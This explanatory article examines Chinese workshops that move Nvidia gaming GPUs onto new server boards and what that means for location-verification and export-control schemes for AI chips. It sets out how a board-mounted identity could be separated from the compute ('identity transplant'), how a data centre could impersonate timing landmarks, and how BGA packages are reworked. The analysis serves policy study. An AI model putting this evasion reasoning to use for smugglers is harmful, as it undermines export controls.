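# GPU rework workshops as evidence of how easily an AI chip can be separated from its identity

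## What do GPU rework workshops have to do with tracking AI chips?

The Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, with a graphics processor (GPU), 24 gigabytes of memory and a cooler so thick that the card blocks three or four slots of a desktop computer. Since late 2023, news sites and hardware forums have described workshops in China that buy such cards, remove the cooler, unsolder the GPU and solder it onto a new circuit board. The new board often holds twice the memory, and its slim cooler pushes air out at one end, so several cards fit side by side in a server, where the buyer runs AI models on them. The old board stays behind, along with its connectors, firmware chip and serial-number sticker.

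Repair technicians use the term "rework" for removing a soldered part and then fitting either the same part or another one. A board transplant moves a working GPU from its original board to a different one.

The workshops transplant GPUs onto new boards for the memory and the cooling. Gaming cards have no location check, so the workshops have none to get around. But their work is relevant to US export controls, which are meant to keep many of the most powerful AI chips out of China. Some chips get through anyway. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Regulators want to know where chips are after they are sold, and the leading technical proposals rely on an identity stored somewhere in the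 hardware. A board transplant separates a GPU from everything on its old board, including its identity if that was stored there, and the GPU still works.

### From die to server

The circuits that do the computing are on the die, a bare piece of silicon. The RTX 4090's die measures about 600 square millimetres and holds about 76 billion transistors. The factory mounts the die face down on a substrate, a small carrier made of resin and copper, which connects the die's thousands of tiny contacts to more widely spaced solder balls on the substrate's underside. The die and substrate together form the package.

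The package sits on a printed circuit board, which also carries the power parts, the connectors and a small memory chip with the firmware that the card needs to start. With a cooler and a metal bracket added, the board becomes a card that slides into a slot. Data-centre GPUs often come instead as modules, which are flat boards without a slot connector. Technicians bolt these onto a larger carrier board, commonly eight to a carrier. The outermost layer is the server, a chassis that holds the cards or modules, ordinary processors, storage and network ports.

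Gaming cards and AI accelerators differ most in where their memory is located. On the RTX 4090, twelve separate GDDR memory chips surround the GPU package, each with its own solder balls. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies inside the same package as the processor. The processor and stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring that connects them. Each of the H100's HBM stacks exchanges data over 1,024 lines, compared with 32 for a GDDR chip of the RTX 4090's generation, and a circuit board could not route that many lines to five stacks around a processor. A workshop can therefore change a gaming card's memory with the same tools that it uses on the GPU, while HBM is removed and installed together with its processor.

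GPU rework workshops nearly always move a whole package from one board to another, with the die still attached to its substrate, though people describing the work often call the part a "die" or a "core". The bumps that join the die to the substrate are around a tenth of a millimetre across, and a hardened resin fills the gaps between them. The balls under the package are several times larger and usually have no resin between them, and the repair trade's equipment is built for parts of that size.

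The loose wording would not matter much for memory upgrades alone, but for chip identity it changes the meaning of the evidence. A workshop that moves whole packages leaves behind only what was on the board, while one that really moved bare dies could also leave behind anything else in the package, including a security chip that the manufacturer had placed next to the processor.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

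Location verification means checking where a chip is, preferably by a method that the chip's owner cannot easily fake. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a review of the options by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals for about $200. A receiver in a data centre full of metal and radio noise may also fail to pick up the satellites. Looking up a chip's internet address is no safer, because a relay in another country can give the chip a different address. IAPS favours methods based on timing.

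A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its identity key, a secret cryptographic key that no other unit has, and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature to rule out a reply from another, closer machine, and records how long the exchange took. Because signals have a maximum speed, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

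Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, which is 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the signed reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the random number went out. That time covers the way there and the way back, so one way took at most 5 milliseconds, and 5 × 200 = 1,000. The key that produced the signature is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. In general, for a round trip of *t* milliseconds,

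distance ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the bound because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS traces a packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York via Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 kilometres. Detours and deliberate delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one reveals very little about its location.

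How quick the reply must be depends on the distance between the landmark and the place to be ruled out. Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao are about 600 kilometres apart, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the reply arrives in under 6 milliseconds; the 10 milliseconds in the example would be too slow. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within all their circles, and IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks are dense.

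However, an owner with a private radio link could send signals faster than fibre does, so a cautious verifier might calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. This would make the circles wider and more likely to cross a border. IAPS's trials with real ping times suggest that chips that are where they should be would then fail the check often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

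In some designs the chip does the timing itself, so the landmarks have to be authenticated as well as the chip. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator of a private data centre can impersonate any outside server, in which case the chip measures its distance to a machine in the same building instead of to the landmark.

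IAPS would combine the timing with a central registry that lists each chip's identifier, buyer and expected location. It estimates that a scheme needing only new software would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Because such a scheme adds no hardware, it has to rely on the identity the chip shipped with, stored in whichever part the manufacturer used.

No US law yet requires any of this. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the act was still being negotiated in mid-November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. The House committee version it quotes would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require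 a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic on-site audits would count as one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told him it could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

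Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a product called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. According to PC Gamer, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's product description covers monitoring and integrity checks but does not mention timing. It describes a free program that customers install themselves, so a smuggler can decline to install it. The program collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates on the device, and an Nvidia service compares them with the values expected for that firmware. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this check.

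### The key and the compute

The 1,000 kilometres in the example is a distance to a key. It is also a distance to the processor that does the computing only if the key and processor are in the same place. IAPS uses the word "asset" for a GPU chip, a graphics card or a server, and the timing calculation is the same for all three. But the distinction matters a great deal in a workshop with a soldering station, where some of these layers can be separated from each other.

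Other tracking methods have the same gap as timing. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described to Semiconductor Engineering a scheme in which neighbouring systems ping one another to detect whether one has been removed. If the part that replies to the pings is on the board, they detect the board's removal, not the chip's. An auditor who reads serial numbers off stickers in a data centre has the same problem.

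The identity holder is the part that stores the identity key or other identifier. Its placement is where it sits, which can be a label, the server, the board, the package or the compute die itself. A manufacturer might, for example, put the key in a small security chip on the board, next to the GPU package. Somebody could then move the package to a new board in another country and leave the old board powered in the registered data centre. If the security chip keeps signing, the landmarks receive prompt and valid replies, and every measurement is correct, but the computing happens elsewhere. An identity transplant is this separation of the identity holder from the compute, so that the identity is reported from one place while the compute runs in another.

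An identity transplant works only under three conditions:

1. The identity holder can be physically separated from the compute.
2. The compute still runs without the holder.
3. The holder still answers without the compute.

How easily an identifier can be physically separated from a chip depends mostly on where the identifier is. A sticker peels off, but soldering can't remove a key built into the die's circuits. Rework workshops can provide evidence about the cases in between, because each successful board transplant removes a GPU package from its board and leaves the package, and sometimes the board, intact.

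Copying a key is a different attack from resoldering a chip. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment maker Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that anyone who extracted such secrets from a chip could in theory give a processor a false identity. That would take laboratory work on the silicon itself, so soldering skill doesn't indicate whether it would succeed.

The designer partly controls whether the compute die runs without the identity holder. A transplanted gaming GPU does run on its new board, given suitable firmware, but nobody designed it to depend on anything left on the old one. A manufacturer who expected transplants could add a binding, a check that prevents the compute die and a separate identity holder from working without each other. A package separated from its own holder would then not work, however well it was soldered.

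The workshops provide no evidence on whether a holder would still respond without the GPU. They have had no reason to keep a stripped board communicating, and a gaming card's board has no registry to report to. Yet the separation stays hidden only if the holder keeps responding. If it stops, the smuggler has a working GPU, but the registry lists a chip that no longer reports. IAPS includes such chips among those that regulators should treat as suspicious, so the smuggler has gained little over disconnecting the network cable.

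## What have the workshops been reported to do, and how reliable are the reports?

Most public information about the conversions comes from hardware news sites, and many of their articles rely on the same few forum posts, videos and sales listings. The strongest evidence comes from a card that somebody has taken apart or a workshop that a named reporter has visited. A video can show the work in detail, but whoever made it chose what to film. A sales listing proves only that somebody offered a card for sale, and an anonymous post is weaker evidence still unless its photographs withstand scrutiny.

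The reports also mix up different jobs. A workshop can fit a slimmer cooler or replace the memory chips while leaving the GPU on its original board. Only a board transplant separates the GPU from its board, so the other jobs don't show how easily a GPU can be separated from an identity stored on the board.

The table lists the main reports. The RTX 5090, which appears in the later reports, is the 2025 successor to the RTX 4090 and has 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 24.

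| Date | What the report describes | Best evidence | Volume claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Factory moves RTX 4090s to slimmer boards | Forum user's account of a visit, with photographs | None |
| December 2023 | One factory's monthly output | Manager's statement to a newspaper | Over 4,000 cards |
| By April 2025 | RTX 4090-series cards with 48 GB | Physical teardown of one card | None |
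| July 2025 | RTX 5090 production line in Shenzhen | Video | "Thousands", a guess by news sites |
| 2025 | Repair shops reuse GPUs from dead boards | First-hand visits and interviews | None |
| September 2026 | Server builders buy RTX 5090s by the pallet | Photographs of doubtful authenticity | Hundreds of cards in view |
| September 2026 | RTX 5090 with 96 GB | Sales listing | None |
| Before September 2026 | RTX 5090 with 128 GB | One screenshot | None |
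| October 2026 | Factories dismantle RTX 5090s for servers | Leaked video | Thousands a day, a news site's estimate |

### The RTX 4090 and its 48-gigabyte version

In November 2023 a user of Tieba, Baidu's forum site, described visiting a Chinese factory that recycled graphics cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers there removed the GPU and memory chips from RTX 4090s and put them on new boards. The new cards had slim blower coolers designed for servers and took up only two slots. The old coolers and bare boards went to China's second-hand markets, sometimes for less than $50.

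Leaked photographs showed pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and later ones also showed cards from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. Despite the article's headline, the factory had reportedly received its cards before the US restrictions on the RTX 4090 took effect, so the post is hardly any evidence of smuggling, though it is still evidence of what the factory could do with a GPU.

A manager at one factory told the Financial Times that he had been responsible for dismantling more than 4,000 GeForce cards (Nvidia's gaming line) in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Factory managers said their main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled AI accelerators before the restrictions. The factories were also testing the RTX 4090D, a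 slower version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia made for China, to see whether it was worth converting.

The figure of 4,000 cards is the best-sourced count in the record because a newspaper got it from someone in a position to know, but it is still one man's figure for his own business. It counts cards that the factory took apart, so the headline's "repurposed" claims more than the figure supports. Some of the cards may have received only a new cooler, and some may not have survived. Over a whole month, 4,000 cards come to about 130 a day.

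By April 2025, the workshops were producing RTX 4090D cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount. Sellers in China were asking 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (roughly $2,700 to $5,500) for one, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Some of the sellers were data centres with more GPUs than they had customers for.

Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that a Russian YouTuber, whose channel name translates as "My Computer", took apart a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and found memory on both sides of the board. The layout was much like that of the older RTX 3090, whose board has places for 24 memory chips. A retail RTX 4090 has 12 chips of 2 gigabytes each, so 24 chips of that size would total 48 gigabytes.

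The card also worked. Windows recognised it with Nvidia's ordinary drivers, and it ran games, language models and synthetic benchmarks. In a half-hour stress test the GPU held about 2.7 gigahertz at 70 °C, while the memory reached 86 °C and the fan was as loud as "an airplane". The card came from XON, a Russian shop that was selling the model for 370,000 roubles (about $4,400), so the shop could have picked a good one. Half an hour is also a short test for a card that a customer might run day and night.

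Even so, the teardown is the most useful piece of evidence about the RTX 4090. It proves that the GPU runs on a board that did not come from a retail RTX 4090, because no retail RTX 4090 board has room for that memory. A teardown cannot easily show whether the GPU was ever on another board. Nvidia sells loose packages to the companies that make graphics cards, and a diverted package could go straight onto a Chinese board without being unsoldered from another card. The evidence that workshops reuse GPUs comes from the forum user's account and the later videos, which describe or show workers removing GPUs from finished cards.

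Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* lists a 48-gigabyte RTX 3090 among earlier Chinese conversions, but this card is less relevant because it can be made without transplanting the GPU. The ordinary RTX 3090 already has 24 memory places, filled with 1-gigabyte chips, and swapping these for 2-gigabyte chips gives 48 gigabytes. Such a conversion shows skill with memory chips, but not necessarily with GPU transplants.

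Sellers in China have also offered desktop cards built around laptop GPUs. These are similarly ambiguous, because a listing does not show whether the GPU was removed from a laptop's board or was an unused part.

### RTX 5090 production lines

Blower versions of the next generation appeared within months of its launch. In April 2025 TechPowerUp (2025) reported one based on the RTX 5090D, the Chinese-market version, using material from the Chinese video site Bilibili that it got through another news site, VideoCardz. The card's power connector had moved to the rear, where it is easier to reach when cards are stacked in a server. In June, photographs on Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, showed a large stock of unbranded cards called "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo". Boxes in the background were labelled for RTX 4090 and RTX 4070 blower cards. TechPowerUp thought this might be a diversion, but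 they might equally have been old boxes.

Tom's Hardware, again drawing on VideoCardz, later reported a blower RTX 5090 priced at 29,000 yuan ($4,156) on the shopping site Taobao. It also found blower versions of the RTX 5080, the RTX 5070 Ti and the modest RTX 5060 Ti. The blower 5060 Ti cost around $573, about $100 more than the gaming version.

Listings like these are poor evidence of transplants. Established brands such as MSI and Manli had sold blower RTX 4090s, so a blower cooler does not prove that a card's GPU came from another card. A premium of $100 also has to cover a new board, a new cooler and the labour. For a card as cheap as the RTX 5060 Ti, building the blower version from new parts may be easier.

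Much better evidence came in July 2025, when the Bilibili creator Ajian Talk published a video from a production line at a Shenzhen company called CT. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes it in detail. The video shows stacks of RTX 5090s from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D in their retail boxes, though Nvidia could legally supply only the reduced "D" versions to China. Workers test each card and reject defective ones. They remove the cooler, unsolder the GPU and memory, and mount both on a two-slot board using industrial soldering equipment. They run the finished cards for 24 hours as a test before shipping them. Up to eight cards fit in one server.

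The video is hard to dismiss as a one-off demonstration, because it shows the whole process and a production line built to repeat it. It is also good advertising for CT. The host says that the company uses only the best chips, contrary to rumours that blower cards contain inferior ones, and the cards reportedly have better components than usual and improved gold plating on their contacts. Viewers cannot check either claim. The video also doesn't show how many GPUs the line damages between the first test and the last, and without that figure viewers cannot tell how routine a transplant is.

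Several outlets then retold the video, and two added the claim that thousands of cards had been converted. Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090*, credited a site called UNIKO's Hardware and wrote that the company had "probably" converted thousands. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* credited another site, Guru3D, and put "thousands" in the headline with no count in the text to support it. It also stated that Nvidia had not yet released the RTX 5090D, months after blower versions of that card had turned up. A site called 3DTested republished the Tom's Hardware article with its own name in place of the original's. All four articles, including the Tom's Hardware original, rely on the same video, so they are not independent sources.

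### Visits to repair shops

The American hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus released the film *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* in August 2025 and later adapted it into an article. For the film, Steve Burke and colleagues booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and other cities and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met middlemen, users and independent repairers, many of whom spoke on the record.

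The repair shops take working chips off the dead boards of export-controlled cards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. According to Gamers Nexus, they are not really part of a black market and just repair what customers bring them. One man the team met in mainland China thought it was no big deal to unsolder a GPU and reball it, which means replacing the solder balls under the package.

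This account is stronger evidence than another factory video because the reporters chose whom to visit and the shops were small. If a repairer with a bench and a few tools considers the job ordinary, a transplant does not depend on a production line like CT's. His remark is still an opinion of his own work, with no success rate to support it.

Gamers Nexus also spoke to a Chinese national living in the United States who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. If "strips" means unsoldering, then GPU packages are leaving the country without their original boards or any identity stored on them. But it may only mean removing the cooler, which is bulky and of little use to a buyer with a server.

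### The pallet photographs and the leaked video of 2026

By September 2026 the RTX 5090 had become scarce. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported on 14 September that the cheapest ones in US shops cost over $5,000, against a launch price of $1,999, and attributed this to builders of AI servers buying gaming cards in bulk. On the same day, MPAK (2026), in *В Сеть попали фотографии сотен GeForce RTX 5090 на палетах*, showed Russian readers photographs of hundreds of the cards on pallets and added that one could only guess how many were sold this way. Schilling, in *Palettenweise RTX 5090 in KI-Servern*, ran the story in German with an image whose file name points to HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site.

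Three days later, Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, warned TechRadar's readers that the photographs behind the story might be AI-generated. This is only a suspicion, but it makes the pallet photographs weak evidence. Even genuine ones would show only that somebody had bought a lot of graphics cards, which a server builder with enough space can use without rework.

An earlier picture, which spread on Reddit, is better supported. It showed five pallets of new MSI RTX 5090s, supposedly in China. MSI did not deny that the picture was authentic and called the cards "unauthorized parallel imports", according to heise online's *MSI: Pallets of GeForce RTX 5090 in China*. Large batches of the restricted card therefore probably reach China, though this doesn't show what happens to them afterwards.

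In October 2026 HKEPC shared footage of workers moving parts from RTX 5090 graphics cards to server boards. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) describes workbenches with dozens of RTX 5090s from Asus, Gigabyte and PNY, as well as Founders Editions, which Nvidia designs itself. Workers take off the coolers, unsolder the GPUs and memory, and transfer them to new server boards with two-slot blower coolers.

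If HKEPC was also the source of the doubtful pallet photographs, that is a reason for some caution about its video. But the work shown closely matches what Ajian Talk had filmed a year earlier. The match is some evidence that the video is real, although anyone faking such a video in 2026 could have copied the older one.

The largest reported figure is Tom's Hardware's estimate that Chinese factories were converting thousands of RTX 5090s a day. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a short summary of that article, points out that the estimate rests on the leaked video. The video shows dozens of cards on benches, which is not enough to establish a daily total for a country.

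The estimate of thousands of cards a day looks too high as a steady rate. At 2,000 cards a day, the trade would need about 15 factories of the size that the Financial Times's manager described, which is conceivable in a region with as much electronics manufacturing as Shenzhen. The supply of cards is a bigger difficulty. According to Fox and Lion's summary, Nvidia had reportedly halted production of the RTX 5090, and partner companies' cards started at $8,500 in the US. At that price, 2,000 cards a day would cost $17 million, and the factories would have to find 60,000 cards a month after production had stopped. They might have done so for a while from stockpiles.

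High prices do not settle the matter either. A halt in production would make the card expensive even if no workshop ever touched one.

### Cards with 96 and 128 gigabytes

On 11 September 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, was offering an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory on Alibaba for $3,888. That memory size is plausible. A standard RTX 5090 has 16 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, but a board with chips on both sides would have 32, and GDDR7 memory also comes in 3-gigabyte chips, which would bring the total to 96 gigabytes. Nvidia's professional RTX Pro 6000 has the same amount.

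The price is much less plausible. Tom's Hardware noted that it was 35% below the US price of an ordinary RTX 5090. A workshop that paid even $5,000 for the card it took apart would lose over $1,100 on each sale before buying any memory chips. Taobao sellers had earlier asked more than $3,888 for a blower card with only the standard 32 gigabytes. Gerke also questioned the price and specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*. Suqiao may have a cheap source of GPUs, or it may be advertising a low price to attract enquiries and planning to quote the real one later. Until somebody buys one and opens it, the listing shows only that a company advertised such a card.

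The evidence for a 128-gigabyte RTX 5090 is weaker still. The X account I_Leak_VN posted that a builder was selling one for $13,200. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted*, reported it as a real product of Chinese factories, but noted that an earlier 96-gigabyte RTX 4090 had turned out to be a one-off. HotHardware's *A GeForce RTX 5090 Modded With 128GB VRAM Commands An Eye-Watering Price* examined the evidence more closely and found only a single screenshot of Nvidia's system-monitoring tool. When someone asked to be put in touch with the seller, the account's owner replied that they did not know him.

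The 128-gigabyte card would also have needed 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) on each of its 32 memory chips, and the hardware leaker harukaze5719 pointed out that no manufacturer was known to be shipping GDDR7 chips of that size. A workshop would therefore have had no known source for them. Tom's Hardware later counted the card among "absurd rumors", which seems about right.

### Counterfeit cards

Fakes are a further reason to distrust listings and photographs. In June 2026 a Chinese hardware dealer known as Brother Zhang showed on Bilibili a card he had bought as a second-hand RTX 4090 for 1,500 yuan (about $221). TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* reports that the chip had the correct model number, AD102-300-A1, but that other markings were in the wrong typeface and one code implied that it was made in 2030. When Zhang took the card apart, he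 found that the GPU die was plastic and the memory chips were also fake. Somebody had glued them on to fill the empty places on the board. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) covers the same card.

Earlier fakes were more convincing. TechSpot describes a "near-perfect" one that a repair shop found earlier in 2026, with laser-etched markings on the memory. In 2025 a Chinese technician found that three of the four RTX 4090s sent to him for repair contained GPUs from older RTX 3090s or 3080s. That proportion can't be applied to the market as a whole, since fakes are more likely than good cards to end up with a repairer. But the case does show that a marking on a chip is poor proof of what the chip is.

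The conversion trade may supply counterfeiters with genuine boards. Each transplant leaves behind a board without its GPU and memory, and such boards have sold for under $50. Zhang at first suspected that somebody had swapped parts on a real card, but his card also had capacitors in the wrong places, so its board may have been fake too.

Stripped cards have also reached buyers outside China. TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a Reddit user paid $4,193 for a used Asus RTX 5090 from a third-party seller on Amazon, and that the card arrived without its GPU or circuit board. The missing board could have gone to a conversion workshop, but it could also be in an ordinary gaming computer.

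### What the record supports

It is well established that Chinese workshops transplant gaming GPUs to new boards as a business. The forum user, the Russian YouTuber, Ajian Talk and Gamers Nexus worked separately, in different places, over about two years. Any one of them could have been fooled or could have exaggerated, but this is very unlikely to be true of all four, since one had a working card in pieces on the table and another had talked to the repairers in person.

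It is also fairly safe to say that the workshops have reworked thousands of cards in total. CT would have little reason to set up a production line for a few dozen, and one manager said his factory alone produced thousands in a month. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the whole industry, and the estimate of thousands a day should not serve as one.

The failure rate of transplants and the lifespan of the converted cards are unknown. Among the cards with expanded memory, the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 exists, the 96-gigabyte RTX 5090 could exist, and the 128-gigabyte RTX 5090 probably does not.

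The doubtful claims matter less for chip identity than for the graphics-card market, because a smuggler who wanted to separate a GPU from an identity on its board would not need 128 gigabytes of memory or a factory that handles thousands of cards a day. The failure rate matters more, because ruining one GPU in three costs far more when each GPU is an AI accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars.

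## How is a GPU moved to a new board, and how hard is it?

A board transplant can ruin a GPU in several ways, and most of them involve heat. The solder under the package has to melt completely, which takes about 217 °C with the usual lead-free alloys, but the package can't get much hotter. Texas Instruments (2014) sets a limit of 260 °C for the package body in its rework instructions for one family of processors, which leaves the technician a window of about 40 degrees. A large GPU package has well over a thousand solder balls that must all melt within that window, and nearly all of them are hidden under the package.

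Electronics factories do the same job when a new board has a bad solder joint, and chip makers publish instructions for it, such as Analog Devices' *AN-1448*, which covers plastic packages with a grid of solder balls underneath. The conversion workshops haven't published their own settings, but solder and plastic behave the same way there as in a factory.

### Removing the package

Workers first test the donor card, which supplies the GPU, as they do on CT's production line in Shenzhen, because a fault on the board can hide a dead GPU. Nasir describes an RTX 4090 in which a failed power transistor had sent 12 volts straight through the GPU. The repairer could confirm that the GPU was dead only after replacing the transistor. A workshop that skips the test may finish the transplant before discovering that the GPU is dead.

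The next step is drying, because packages and circuit boards absorb moisture from the air. At soldering temperatures the moisture turns to steam, which can split a package's layers apart, a failure engineers call popcorn cracking. Analog Devices recommends baking the board for at least four hours at 125 °C if its other parts can withstand that. The articles about CT and about individual repairers don't mention baking, so it is unclear how many workshops do it.

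A rework station then heats the board from below and blows hot air onto the package from above. Heating only from above would bend the board, because its upper side would expand more than its lower side. The package can also warp, so an article in SMT007 Magazine, a trade journal for circuit-board assembly, recommends keeping the temperature difference across it below 10 °C. Technicians find the right settings by doing trial runs with temperature sensors attached to the package and the board. They have to repeat this for each new combination of package and board, because a thick board full of copper heats up more slowly than a thin one. Tape shields the neighbouring parts. Analog Devices says the package should spend less than a minute at the temperature where solder melts.

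Once all the solder is liquid, a suction tool lifts the package off. If it pulls while some of the solder balls are still solid, it can tear copper pads loose. A torn pad on the old board hardly matters if the workshop will sell that board for scrap, but a torn pad on the package damages the expensive part. SMT007 Magazine's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* (2025) explains that some military and aviation electronics have resin between the package and the board. The resin spreads mechanical stress, but it would also make the package much harder to remove.

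Analog Devices also advises never reusing a part that has come off a board, which would rule out moving a GPU to a new one. However, its guide is for factories that remove a defective part and have a new one ready. A workshop reuses the GPU because it is the one part the workshop cannot easily buy new.

### Soldering it to the new board

When a package comes off, some solder stays on the package and some on the board. The solder left on the package is uneven, so the technician removes it, usually with a soldering iron and a copper braid that soaks up the melted solder. Too much heat or pressure at this step can also damage the pads.

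The technician then replaces the solder balls. *BGA Reballing Procedure* (2011), from IPC, the electronics industry's main standards body, uses a stencil with a ball in each hole. The technician spreads flux (a chemical that removes oxide) on the pads, lays the package on the stencil and heats both until the balls stick. IPC rates the skill level as "Advanced". The balls have to be the same size, because one large ball can keep those around it from touching the board.

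Outside the grey market, defence and aerospace companies use reballing to replace lead-free balls with tin-lead ones, which they consider more reliable. An international standard covers the procedure. DLA's *IEC/TS 62647-4 BGA Re-balling* (2016), a presentation on that standard from the US Defense Logistics Agency, includes a flowchart in which the job stops if the component would not survive the temperature for lead-free solder.

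The technician positions the package with an optical system that lays an image of its solder balls over an image of the board's pads. The position doesn't have to be perfect, because the surface tension of molten solder pulls the package into line. Analog Devices accepts an error of up to half the width of a pad, or 0.2 millimetres on a pad 0.4 millimetres wide. A larger error can let molten solder bridge two pads and cause a short circuit.

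The second heating, called reflow, joins the package to the board. If either warps during reflow, some balls lose contact. One common result is a "head-in-pillow" joint, in which the solder on the board melts but doesn't merge with the ball, so the ball just rests in it. According to SMT007 Magazine, an X-ray may miss such a joint. X-rays find most bridges, and an electrical test finds joints that are open at the time. A joint that barely touches can pass both and fail later, when the card heats up and its parts expand. This is a good reason for CT to run its finished cards for 24 hours.

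### Why the package survives

Manufacturers design packages to withstand more than one reflow. On a support forum, an Intel employee posting as NurAiman_M_Intel said the limit for the company's Arria 10 chips is three. The industry standard behind that figure assumes two passes through the oven, one for each side of the board, and one removal. AMD's *"Vega 10" Databook* (2017) gives the same limit for a graphics processor with HBM in its package.

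A transplant exceeds this limit. SMT007 Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?* counts two heat cycles for reballing alone, although some ways of removing the old balls keep the die cooler. Added up, a transplanted GPU goes through four to six:

| Stage | Heat cycles for the package |
|---|---|
| Assembly of the original card | 1 or 2 |
| Removal from the original board | 1 |
| Removal of the old balls | 0 or 1 |
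| Attachment of new balls | 1 |
| Soldering to the new board | 1 |
| **Total** | **4 to 6** |

The manufacturer vouches for only three cycles, but packages don't suddenly fail at the fourth. The bumps between the die and the substrate may melt again each time, but the hardened resin around them holds the die in place. Damage builds up gradually at the pads, where molten solder dissolves a little of the metal and forms a brittle compound with it. This brittle layer thickens with every cycle.

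On the package side, this wear can be slow. *Reliability of Ball Grid Arrays Converted from Pb-free to Tin-Lead* (Dennehy, 2016) reports tests on one type of small package with 54 balls, in which groups of four parts were reballed up to ten times. After ten rounds, scans showed no cracks or separated layers. The protective nickel on the pads had thinned from about 6.3 to 4.3 micrometres, and when the testers pushed balls off sideways, the solder broke before the pads did. But Dennehy's employer reballs chips commercially, and its robotic process was gentler than a soldering iron. The tests checked only for mechanical damage, not whether the chips still worked. The draft standard they followed advised against reworking a part more than twice.

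Boards seem to wear faster. In *Copper Pad Dissolution and Microstructure Analysis of Reworked Plastic Grid Array Assemblies*, Nie, Osterman and Pecht replaced 676-ball packages one, three and five times at the same positions on a board, using a new package each time so that only the board accumulated wear. After five replacements with lead-free solder, the board's copper pads were about half as thick as those soldered with tin-lead paste. At the pads' edges, the brittle compound had almost entirely replaced the copper. The researchers recommend no more than three reworks.

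A conversion workshop avoids most of this board wear because it solders the old package to a new board. The package seems to tolerate rework better than the board does, at least if its pads have a nickel layer. However, both studies used packages much smaller than a GPU's, and neither ran them for months at 450 watts. The package and the board expand by different amounts when they get hot, which strains the rigid solder balls between them every time a workload starts or stops. Reworked joints may also wear out earlier. *Temperature Cycling Reliability of Reballed and Reworked Ball Grid Array Packages* (Nie, 2010) found that assemblies became less reliable after multiple reworks. A transplanted GPU can therefore work well on delivery but have a shorter life than an untouched one.

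### Where the new boards come from

A gaming card's own board fits poorly in a server, even with a slim cooler. Its power connector is on the long upper edge, where the cable needs about 35 millimetres of clearance that server cases don't have, according to Khan's *GeForce RTX 5090 Reportedly Has Easy Availability In China*. The new boards therefore have the connector at the end of the card.

China has plenty of people who can design such a board. Chinese companies legally build many Nvidia cards that they are not allowed to keep. Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that these companies make the circuit boards for Nvidia's products, source nearly all the parts on them and sometimes do the engineering.

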